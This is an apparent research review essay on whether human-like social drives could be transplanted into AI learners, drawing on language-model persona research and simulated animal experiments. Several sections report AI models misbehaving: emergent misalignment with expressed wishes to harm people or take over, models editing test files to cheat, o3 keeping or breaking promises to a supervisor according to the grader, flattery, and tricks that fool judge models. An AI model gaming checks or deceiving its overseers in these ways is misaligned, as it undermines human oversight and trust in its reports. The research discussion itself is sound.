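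Keramati and Gutkin's learner warmed itself before it got cold and could weigh hunger against other needs, so calling it "reactive" is unfair. But the objection is right that achievement has no obvious set level. The child can't use a signal from her body to decide whether to finish her homework or visit her friend, unless she has learned to connect those choices with something the signal rewards. On both Byrnes's account and shard theory, she settles such conflicts with values she has acquired, and her drives matter because they helped to form those values.

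Zhang and colleagues gave their agent its weights, so their work doesn't show how a learner could acquire them. They also had to make repeated, similar actions count for less, since otherwise the agent might go on cleaning a clean table. A homeostatic reward does this by itself. Because nobody else lives in the simulated home, they merged caring for others and following rules into a single value, "stewardship" of the household.

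## Drive-like rewards in pretrained language models

Zhang and colleagues could give their household agent a value called "achievement" because its language model had already learned the word's meaning from human text, without ever having been hungry or lonely. If training on such text also leads a model to act as decent people do, an engineer might be able to give the agent humanlike values without copying any drives.

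### Values without drives

Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, argued in 2023 that people's values are mostly concepts they absorb from their culture, largely through language. The cortex forms concepts such as loyalty and honesty by learning to predict what others will say and do, and links them to each other and to words like "good". In his account, inborn drives only loosely constrain these concepts. The drives dominate when someone is starving or in danger, but a comfortable adult seldom gets strong signals from them and instead asks what they *should* do, usually answering with what they learned from their culture.

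Reward still has a role. A child who keeps hearing people praise loyalty comes to like the idea of being loyal, and that liking spreads to related concepts. Millidge thinks this spreading explains why people so often hold the same sets of political opinions even when the opinions have no logical connection. A language model trained on enough text should form a similar web of associations, so he thinks engineers should concentrate on connecting reward to the right concepts and leave out the brainstem's circuits. They might even improve on evolution, because the values people express in writing are more admirable than their behavior.

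Byrnes objected that impressing one's friends is as basic a reward as eating, and that a warm, well-fed person still wants to do it. Millidge agreed that status is rewarding in itself, but said that people win it in very different ways in different cultures, so learned concepts must come between the drive and the behavior. This reply weakens the case for leaving the drives out. If a child learns from her culture what a good friend does, but wants to be one because of a drive, then a model that learns only from the culture lacks that drive. Another reader suspected that the values people put into words are the ones that spread well, which may not be the ones they care about most. Millidge called the proposal speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects.

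### How a model comes to act on what it reads

A person can know what loyalty is without being loyal, but *Foom & Doom 2* argues that pretraining turns a language model's knowledge of how people behave into behavior. When a network learns that the next letter of a text is "a", it also becomes more likely to produce an "a" there, because its predictions serve as its outputs. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation" of observations into behavior and thinks that brains do nothing like it. A child who hears her friend apologize learns to expect the words, but to say them herself she has to move her own mouth, which she will do only if she wants to. People also choose whom to imitate. They are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

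A language model in the robot could therefore apologize, share and comfort without wanting anything, simply because people in its training text did. To show how little this leaves for reward to do, Byrnes gives some figures, which he describes as somewhat made up, for a model's chance of producing a difficult mathematical proof:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random connections | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
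| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After reward based on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reward for answers that a program can check | 30% |

On these figures, pretraining doubles the chance of success about 156 times, and the later stages double it about 8 more times. Pretraining accounts for about 95% of the doublings, which is why Byrnes describes reward training as favoring some existing patterns over others. But a user would see the model go from almost always failing to succeeding nearly a third of the time, and would credit the reward with all of that improvement. Both descriptions fit the figures, so people can agree on what happened in training and still disagree about how much the reward contributed.

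### A character learned from text

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think the patterns that reward selects among are characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story, a network has to model what David wants and believes. By the end of pretraining, it can simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots from films. *Post-training*, meaning all later stages of training, then refines one character, the helpful "Assistant" that users talk to. Marks and colleagues are wary of ascribing beliefs or values to the network, but they think it makes sense to ascribe them to the Assistant, as readers ascribe them to David.

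The Assistant has human habits that nobody seems to have trained into it. Claude has written about "our ancestors", and while running a vending machine business it told a customer that it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, adds that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't humanlike.

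Evidence from inside the networks is stronger. Marks and colleagues review studies in which the same patterns of activity appear when a network processes text about sycophantic or secretive people and when the Assistant behaves that way. Adding such a pattern to the network's activity produces the behavior. Another study found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters. This direction exists even before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful professionals. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case such studies would miss anything post-training added.

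Conversations can also move a model away from the Assistant. Anthropic's *assistant axis* describes usually helpful models that start to amplify a user's delusions or adopt an evil alter ego, and emotional conversations can cause this drift. This would be a serious weakness in the household robot, because its friend most needs it to be kind when she is upset.

If this theory is right, human drives still help explain the Assistant's kindness, but indirectly. People with social drives wrote the text that the model learned to continue.

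### When narrow training changes the whole character

Training a person to do one bad thing might leave the rest of their conduct alone. With a language model, Marks and colleagues expect wider effects, because each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. In its simplest form, their idea is Bayes's rule:

P(character | response) = P(response | character) × P(character) / P(response)

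where P(character) is how likely the model considers a character before the example, and P(response | character) is how likely that character would be to respond in this way.

Suppose a robot's model gives a 95% probability that the robot is playing a kind friend and a 5% probability that it is playing a cheat. Training then rewards the robot for holding a photograph of a smile up to its own camera. A kind friend might do that 1% of the time and a cheat 50% of the time. The reward therefore raises the probability that the robot is playing a cheat from 5% to about 72%, and a cheat will probably also lie about who broke the glass. In a robot that had learned from scratch, the same reward would mainly have made it more likely to hold up photographs.

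In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express desires to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names later said that the United States had 38 states, as someone from the 19th century might. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger as the model became misaligned and was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. The misbehavior increased when they strengthened the pattern and decreased when they suppressed it.

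If users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, the model learns to write the same code without becoming malicious. This is the best evidence that it is drawing conclusions about a character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Suppose the robot's friend had asked it to show the photograph to the camera, and both characters would have obliged 90% of the time. The probability of the cheat would then stay at 5%.

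Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that stronger models are more vulnerable to this kind of spreading than weaker ones. If he is right, an engineer can't count on a more capable model to limit the effects of a faulty smile detector to smiles.

Betley and colleagues trained on examples, whereas a drive works by reward. There is less evidence on reward, but it points the same way. Some of the open-source models described earlier, which earned reward by cheating on their tasks, also misbehaved outside those tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, after learning to edit test files, became much more inclined to please graders in general. The persona account explains the misbehavior more easily than the desire to please graders. Cheats who also lie are common in novels, but a strong preference for a grader's taste in code over a user's is an unusual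 trait in a fictional character, so reward training may have had to build more of it.

### Adding moral rewards

Few researchers have given a language model anything like an inborn social drive. The nearest attempts use games. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023), pairs of agents that learned from scratch repeatedly played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agents received rewards based on moral theories, in addition to or instead of their winnings. Some of these rewards depended on the consequences for both players, while others depended on whether the agent kept a norm or showed a virtue.

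Illustrative payoffs show how much the choice of reward matters. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table gives an agent's best choice in a single round against a player whose choice is fixed.

| The agent's reward | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | Defect (4 against 3) | Defect (1 against 0) |
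| Both players' payoffs added together | Cooperate (6 against 4) | Cooperate (4 against 2) |
| Its own payoff, minus 3 for betraying a cooperator | Cooperate (3 against 1) | Defect (1 against 0) |

The second agent is the most generous, and a selfish partner can exploit it forever. The third treats cooperators well and defends itself against everyone else.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi gave similar rewards to Gemma 2, a pretrained language model with about 2 billion parameters, while it played the prisoner's dilemma. The model could unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

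The two studies are useful to compare because their rewards are so similar. All an agent trained from scratch can learn about betrayal is which moves reduce its reward. Gemma 2 had been trained on text about betrayal before it played its first round, so the transfer to new games might mean that the reward became linked to a concept the model already had. But the games are similar, and a habit of choosing a certain kind of option could transfer just as well. The unlearning of the selfish strategy offers only limited reassurance, because later training with a selfish reward could presumably reverse it.

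Moral dilemmas described in words are a harder test of transfer. *MoralReason* (2025) used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, to reward a model for reasoning and deciding according to one moral theory. After 150 training steps, the model rewarded for following moral rules scored 0.657 for rule-based decisions on unfamiliar dilemmas, up from 0.207. It scored 0.265 for judging by consequences and 0.079 for virtue ethics. Training toward consequences also worked, but training toward virtue ethics worked less well.

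These three scores add up to about 1, so they look like shares of the model's decisions, and a gain for one theory has to reduce the combined share of the others. The model didn't necessarily lose any understanding of consequences. Such a large change after so little training suggests that the reward mostly changed which of several familiar theories the model applied.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) makes a more revealing comparison, between models rewarded for moral actions, as in Tennant and colleagues' work, and models rewarded for moral reasoning, which another language model scores from 0 to 4. It then tests both groups with "persona attacks", prompts that press a model to take on a different character. These prompts should easily undo the effect of the reward if it only selected a character, but not if it gave the model a value of its own. One weakness is that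 nobody has checked the reasoning scores against people's moral judgments.

*Self-other overlap* training is meant to copy something closer to empathy, without rewarding moral acts. In 2024, Carauleanu and colleagues trained language models so that their internal activity when processing a statement about someone else became more like their activity for a matching statement about themselves. The models then deceived others less often in simple scenarios, such as one in which a would-be burglar asks where to find something valuable. The designers had imposed roughly the sharing of circuits that Soares doubted gradient descent would discover unaided. But telling a burglar the truth isn't a sign of caring about anyone. The method might help with the part of Byrnes's proposal in which the child uses her concept of her own pleasure to understand her friend's, though the engineer would still have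 to make the friend's pleasure rewarding.

### What heavier reward training does

Byrnes thinks that the humanlike part of a language model is real and that training on rewards can erode it. *Foom & Doom 2* divides a pretrained model's behavior into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn to betrayal given the chance, and behavior that is incoherent or bad-tempered. If the shares start at 45%, 5% and 50%, human feedback removes most of the third kind but reinforces the first two equally, so they grow to about 90% and 10%. Rewarding results, such as code that passes its tests, then reinforces whatever behavior produces them. Byrnes expects this to increase the share of treacherous behavior, and doesn't know whether better training tasks could prevent that entirely.

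In August 2026 he refined this into a claim that each kind of training has its own characteristic fault:

| What the training favors | Expected fault | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Any human vice, such as jealousy or spite | The Bing chatbot, which urged a journalist to leave his wife |
| Human approval | Flattery | GPT-4o |
| Passing an automatic check | Doing anything that satisfies the check | The attack on Hugging Face |
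| Approval from another language model | Tricks that the judge doesn't notice | Models that lie or cheat on tasks too hard for the judge to follow |

Byrnes says he isn't a heavy user of language models and relies on other people's reports. He expects the faults to mix, so a model that guesses what kind of grader it faces may behave differently for each kind. When a reader suggested that imitation was the least frightening of the four, Byrnes found this reasonable but pointed out that models trained mainly by imitation are less capable.

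The table implies that an engineer who tries to transplant one human drive into the robot may get a different failure from each kind of reward. If the robot is rewarded whenever its friend says she is pleased, it may learn to tell her that her terrible song is wonderful. If the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a smile detector, the robot may hold up the photograph. If another language model judges its kindness, the robot may learn to look kind in ways that score well with the judge. Such a judge also has preferences of its own, like the reward models that favored freedom or love.

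Evidence that post-training makes language models less humanlike gives Byrnes some support. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They measured how much probability each model gave to people's actual responses. Post-trained models almost always did worse than the pretrained models they came from. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even though the pretrained versions kept getting better at predicting people.

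These differences are small, and most of the tasks have little to do with values. In a typical task, people decide whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. The models trained to reason may also have stopped making the same errors as humans, as their developers wanted. Telling a model the age, nationality and other details of the person it was predicting made almost no difference, so the models may capture the character of types of people better than that of individuals. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports a comparable shift in writing, away from ordinary human text.

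Post-training can also bring models closer to people. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, which was post-trained to predict human responses in experiments. On new tasks, it predicted people's responses better than its pretrained version did, by 0.28 standard deviations. Whether post-training makes a model more or less humanlike depends on what the model is trained to do, so an accurate social drive might make it more humanlike.

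Language models' moral behavior leaves room for a drive-like reward to improve it. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), language models played repeated games in which the moral choice was often the less profitable one, and no model behaved morally throughout. They behaved least morally in the prisoner's dilemma and when their opponents behaved badly. GPT-4o mini was the most moral model, and DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Qwen 3 model were the least. Those two had extensive reward training in reasoning, so their low ranking fits what Byrnes would predict, but they differ from GPT-4o mini in too many other ways to show that this training was the cause.

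### Is late training a veneer?

Zador calls post-training a "veneer", claiming that the layer is thin and comes off easily. He has previously underestimated what models can learn from text. He told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that until he tried ChatGPT, he had insisted that a language model would never be any good without some grounding in the physical world. An early version failed when he asked what was wrong with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti, but GPT-4 answered at length.

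Some observations suggest a thin layer. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation markers, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file instead of a poem, as a pretrained model might.

But another of their tests shows that post-training can also affect what the model writes when it isn't writing as the Assistant. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means a simple probability problem, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They cut the message off just before the result and let the model continue it *as the user*. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favored the outcome that led to the task the Assistant preferred, whereas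 the pretrained model typically gave each side about 50%.

Reward training can also add abilities, although researchers disagree about how often it does. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. By late in its reward training, OpenAI's o3 mostly kept or broke its promise to a supervisor depending on what it believed the grader valued. Training that changes behavior this much is more than superficial. Zador's second claim is better supported, since a little narrow training, or even an emotional conversation, can bring out a very different character in a model. The experiments on the timing of values training suggest that some kinds of values hold up better when they are taught earlier, but this depends on the method.

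### Picked out or built

A value that reward selects from those learned in pretraining should appear after little training, come with other traits of the same character, and have recognizable traces in the pretrained model. A value that reward creates should take longer to appear and should match the details of the reward, including its mistakes. These signs suggest that training mostly selected the moral theories in *MoralReason* and the malice of models trained on insecure code. o3's tendency to side with its grader grew during training and changed with its beliefs about what the grader would reward, so reward seems more likely to have created it, perhaps from what the model had learned in pretraining about people who work for grades.

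An engineer who briefly rewarded the robot's language model for pleasing its friend would therefore probably get a character drawn from the pretraining text, resembling the friends people write about. Much of that character's conduct, such as how it treats a friend who has become dull or ill, would come from that text, because the reward had never applied to it. With much longer training, the robot's conduct would depend less on the text and more on whatever the reward actually measured. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues were unsure how far this shift had gone. They had not noticed their theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they thought it plausible that it would.

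They also describe how reward could build a simple routine for choosing among characters without changing any of the characters. A model trained to keep users engaged could learn to try out characters and keep whichever one holds the user's attention. The whole system could then pursue attention even if none of the characters wanted it. Under a reward for smiles, the robot might be a comedian with one friend and a flatterer with another, and each character might seem sincere. The drive would have built only the routine that switches between them, and that routine would drop a character that cared about the friend as soon as another got more smiles.

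## Comparisons in which the drives are alike and the learner differs

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparisons that change several things at once. A more direct test would give different learners the same drive and the same surroundings, then compare what they come to pursue. If they pursued different things, the difference in how they learn would be the most likely cause.

Researchers can control almost everything a young fish or chick sees, which nobody can do with a child, because these animals can move about soon after hatching and don't need a parent. A group at Indiana University builds virtual copies of the animals' tanks and cages and raises simulated animals in them. The drive is the hardest thing to match, because the researchers wrote the simulated fish's reward themselves but nobody knows exactly what rewards a real fish.

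### Fish in a virtual tank

In 2004, Engeszer and colleagues raised young zebrafish for several months with companions of one of two pigment types. The fish later strongly preferred the familiar type, whatever their own pigment. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, ran a similar experiment with eight simulated fish. Four were orange and four were blue, and each group grew up in its own small white cup. Each fish saw through a low-resolution camera and learned by PPO. Their only reward was for curiosity. A network predicted what a fish would see after each movement, and the fish received more reward when the prediction was worse.

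After a million steps, McGraw and colleagues stopped all learning and placed each fish between an orange shoal and a blue one. On average, the fish spent about 86% of their time near the familiar color. Five spent more than 90% of it there, while the other three spent 55% to 63%. When all eight fish swam together, each stayed closer to its own group.

McGraw and colleagues explain that a reward for the unpredictable led to a preference for the familiar because the other fish were the most unpredictable things in the cup. Each fish learned to approach them and kept doing so after learning stopped. The researchers expect that if learning had continued, the fish would have kept looking for new surprises and probably not come to prefer their own group. This makes the preference look more like a habit than a value.

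The experiment shows that a network trained by backpropagation can develop a fishlike preference without an inborn social drive. Lee, Wood and Wood report a similar result for curious agents raised together in *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning*. But real zebrafish may have a social drive. If they do, two learners with different drives reached the same preference, which doesn't show what would happen if the drives were the same.

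Curiosity doesn't always make agents sociable. *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) describes simulations at Google DeepMind in which two agents moved around a circle. An agent felt a buzz when it crossed the other agent, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that followed the other agent at a set distance. With only a curiosity reward, the agents showed no overall preference for each other, but they did when rewarded for imitating and being imitated, or for influencing and being influenced.

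Fernando and colleagues explain that a curious agent can always find outcomes that its imperfect predictor fails to predict, even with a fixed object. Curiosity therefore rewards different things in an agent with a good predictor than in an agent with a poor one. An engineer could copy the code for this drive exactly and still change what it rewards by changing the learner. The same would be true of a drive that responds to the child's thoughts about her friend.

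### Chicks and their first object

Chicks are a useful comparison because they imprint on the first suitable object they see. In an experiment published in 2013, Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber. The only object each chick saw was a virtual one, rocking back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), Pak, Lee and colleagues raised 312 simulated chicks in virtual copies of the same chambers and rewarded each for one of three kinds of curiosity.

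The researchers then tested whether the chicks preferred the familiar object to a blank screen. In a harder test, they showed the familiar object from new angles beside an unfamiliar object of the same size and color.

| Result | Real chicks | Simulated chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the familiar object rather than a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Share that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Share that recognized the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

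In the harder test, about a fifth of the simulated chicks preferred the strange object. The object appeared from the angle they were used to, so its image was often closer to what they had seen before.

The learner may not be responsible for the whole gap. Average time near the familiar object also depended on the kind of curiosity, ranging from 50% with one kind to 67% with another, and real chicks presumably have drives other than curiosity. But the simulated chicks also differed much more from one another than the real ones, even though they all had the same network design and grew up in very simple surroundings. Pak and colleagues speculate that animals have developmental programs that keep learning within narrow limits. Without something similar, a hundred identical robots given the same drive might form a wide range of attachments.

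### One reward in several networks

A later experiment from the same group comes closer to the transplant, because it kept the reward the same while changing the network. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) replaced curiosity with a reward for imprinting. A simulated chick's reward equalled the fraction of its view that the object filled.

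The researchers gave this reward to chicks with small, medium and large visual networks. They also tried a filter that emphasizes movement, as the retina does, a network with short-term memory, and ten times as much training. Each of the six groups had 30 chicks, and 170 of the 180 learned to approach the object, so by that measure alone the drive worked in nearly all of them.

The simulated chicks differed from real chicks when the background changed. During training, the object had always appeared against the same background. Real chicks still recognized it against new backgrounds, but none of the six kinds of simulated chick did. When both objects appeared on the same background, simulated chicks with the small network chose between them at random. They had apparently learned to approach the object and its background together, or mainly the background. This resembles the outcome in which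 a learner acquires the same kind of value but attaches it to a different object. For example, if the robot's friend had only ever laughed in one kitchen, the robot might become attached to the kitchen.

Garimella and colleagues also gave the artificial chicks powerful pretrained vision networks, including Meta's Segment Anything, which had learned from more than a billion annotations. These chicks failed too, even though parts of the networks did separate the object from its background. The researchers suspect that the difficulty is in choosing which features to use, not in finding them. If so, giving a drive to a model that already has the right concepts may not be enough to make the model use them.

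Other experiments support that diagnosis. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024), networks trained without any reward on simulated views from a chick's chamber learned to recognize objects from new angles much as chicks do. In *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), transformers trained on such views grouped new objects by shape instead of color, unless the researchers limited the range of views. In the 2024 experiment, however, a separate classifier was given correct answers to learn how to interpret the networks' patterns. A chick gets no such answers, so the test was easier for the networks.

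The background experiment doesn't show that a drive needs a brain-like learner. Real chicks may tell objects from backgrounds by noticing that the two move separately, as human babies do. The filter and the short-term memory were attempts to give the simulated chicks this ability, and a better attempt might succeed. More varied experience would probably help too, since a child sees her friend in many rooms. All the simulated chicks learned by PPO, and none had hunger, thirst or a body temperature to maintain, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference from a real chick mattered. Samantha Wood (2026), who worked on these studies, now argues that animal-like abilities can come from general-purpose networks in specialized bodies.

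The reverse experiment keeps the learner and changes the drive. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) gave 20 intrinsic rewards to the same network design in the same simulated fruit fly, and compared the simulated flies' behavior with recordings of real flies walking on a ball in the dark. Some of the simulated flies never turned, or turned only one way. A reward for developing a set of clearly different skills gave the best match. It reproduced much of the variation between individual flies. With this reward, the network's internal activity also predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds in advance, as a signal in the fly's brain does.

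*Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar match for young zebrafish, using a different reward. An artificial network with a suitable drive can evidently explore much as an animal does. But Kutscher and colleagues chose the reward, out of 20, that best matched the flies, and nobody knows whether flies have that drive. Some of the other rewards matched the flies' average turning without producing the advance signal, so similar behavior can have different internal causes.

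### Birds, mammals and octopuses

Birds and mammals are a natural example of this comparison. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025), their last common ancestor lived about 324 million years ago. The pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, became a layered cortex in mammals but mostly clusters of cells in birds. Yet many birds live in flocks and form lasting pairs. Birds also have mesotocin, a close relative of oxytocin, which seems to influence how much company zebra finches seek. Similar chemical signals may therefore support attachments in brains with quite different layouts.

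How much an engineer can learn from this comparison depends on how different the two learners are. Garimella and colleagues suspect that bird and mammal brains are identical at the level of detail an engineer needs. *Conscious birds* (2025) describes layers, columns and repeated circuits in the bird pallium that resemble those of the cortex, but only in sensory areas.

Researchers have also argued for decades about whether birds and mammals inherited these circuits. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes embryo evidence that the mammalian cortex and a comparable bird structure grow from different parts of the pallium. Research published in *Science* in 2025 supports separate origins, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*. AlphaGalileo's *Complex Evolution*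 reports that a Heidelberg team found some neurons in a part of the bird pallium that resemble those of the mammalian cortex and others that are fundamentally different. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* (2026) adds that most types of inhibitory neuron are shared but the excitatory neurons have diverged. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) still calls the question of which regions correspond a long-standing debate.

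Comparing birds with mammals is more interesting if their learning circuits evolved separately, because evolution then produced two learners that both support lasting bonds. But if those circuits ended up similar, birds are a weaker test of what happens when the learner is different. Birds and mammals may also share a learning rule, since in both, dopamine neurons connect densely to the areas that combine information. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists these connections among the features that complex thought may require. Birds are therefore good evidence that attachment doesn't need a layered cortex, but they provide little evidence that it would survive in a learner trained by backpropagation.

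Octopuses are much more distant relatives. They usually live alone and sometimes eat one another. In 2018, Edsinger and Dölen gave four of them MDMA, the drug that restored social learning in adult mice. Each octopus could move between a chamber with an object and a chamber with a caged male, with an empty chamber in the middle. After the drug, the octopuses spent more time near the male. If the drug caused this, a chemical system that affects social behavior in mammals may also affect it in a radically different brain.

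The evidence is weak, however. Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019), in *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior*, point out that no octopus received a placebo. Three of the four had been in an earlier test with the same male, so they might have learned that he was harmless. The original paper reused the results from that test as their "before" measurements without disclosing it. Edsinger and Dölen had noted that the octopuses touched the male's container with the undersides of their bodies, but Amodio and colleagues reply that octopuses often explore lifeless objects in this way.

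Zebrafish provide some support for a shared chemistry. *The Non-Peptide Arginine-Vasopressin v1a Selective Receptor Antagonist, SR49059* (2017) reports that MDMA made them more sociable, and that a drug blocking receptors for a vasopressin-like hormone prevented the effect. But in both zebrafish and octopuses, MDMA produced a brief change in behavior rather than a learned attachment.

### From company to kindness

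All these social tests measure only where an animal or agent spends its time, which doesn't show that it has moral values. A child can enjoy her friend's company without caring whether the friend enjoys hers. Drug experiments suggest that sociability and concern for others can vary separately in rats too. MDMA can increase rodents' social contact, yet *The entactogen MDMA … disrupts helping behaviour* (2026) reports that the drug interfered with helping in male rats.

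The simulated fish and chicks could not have passed a test of kindness. Their small networks learned to find colors and shapes but learned nothing about what another animal feels, so they had no concept of a companion's pleasure for a drive like Sympathy Reward to reward. Tennant and colleagues came closer to testing moral choice with games in which they gave similar moral rewards to agents trained from scratch and to a pretrained language model. But those were separate studies with different tests, so they can't show how much the learner changed what the agents came to value.
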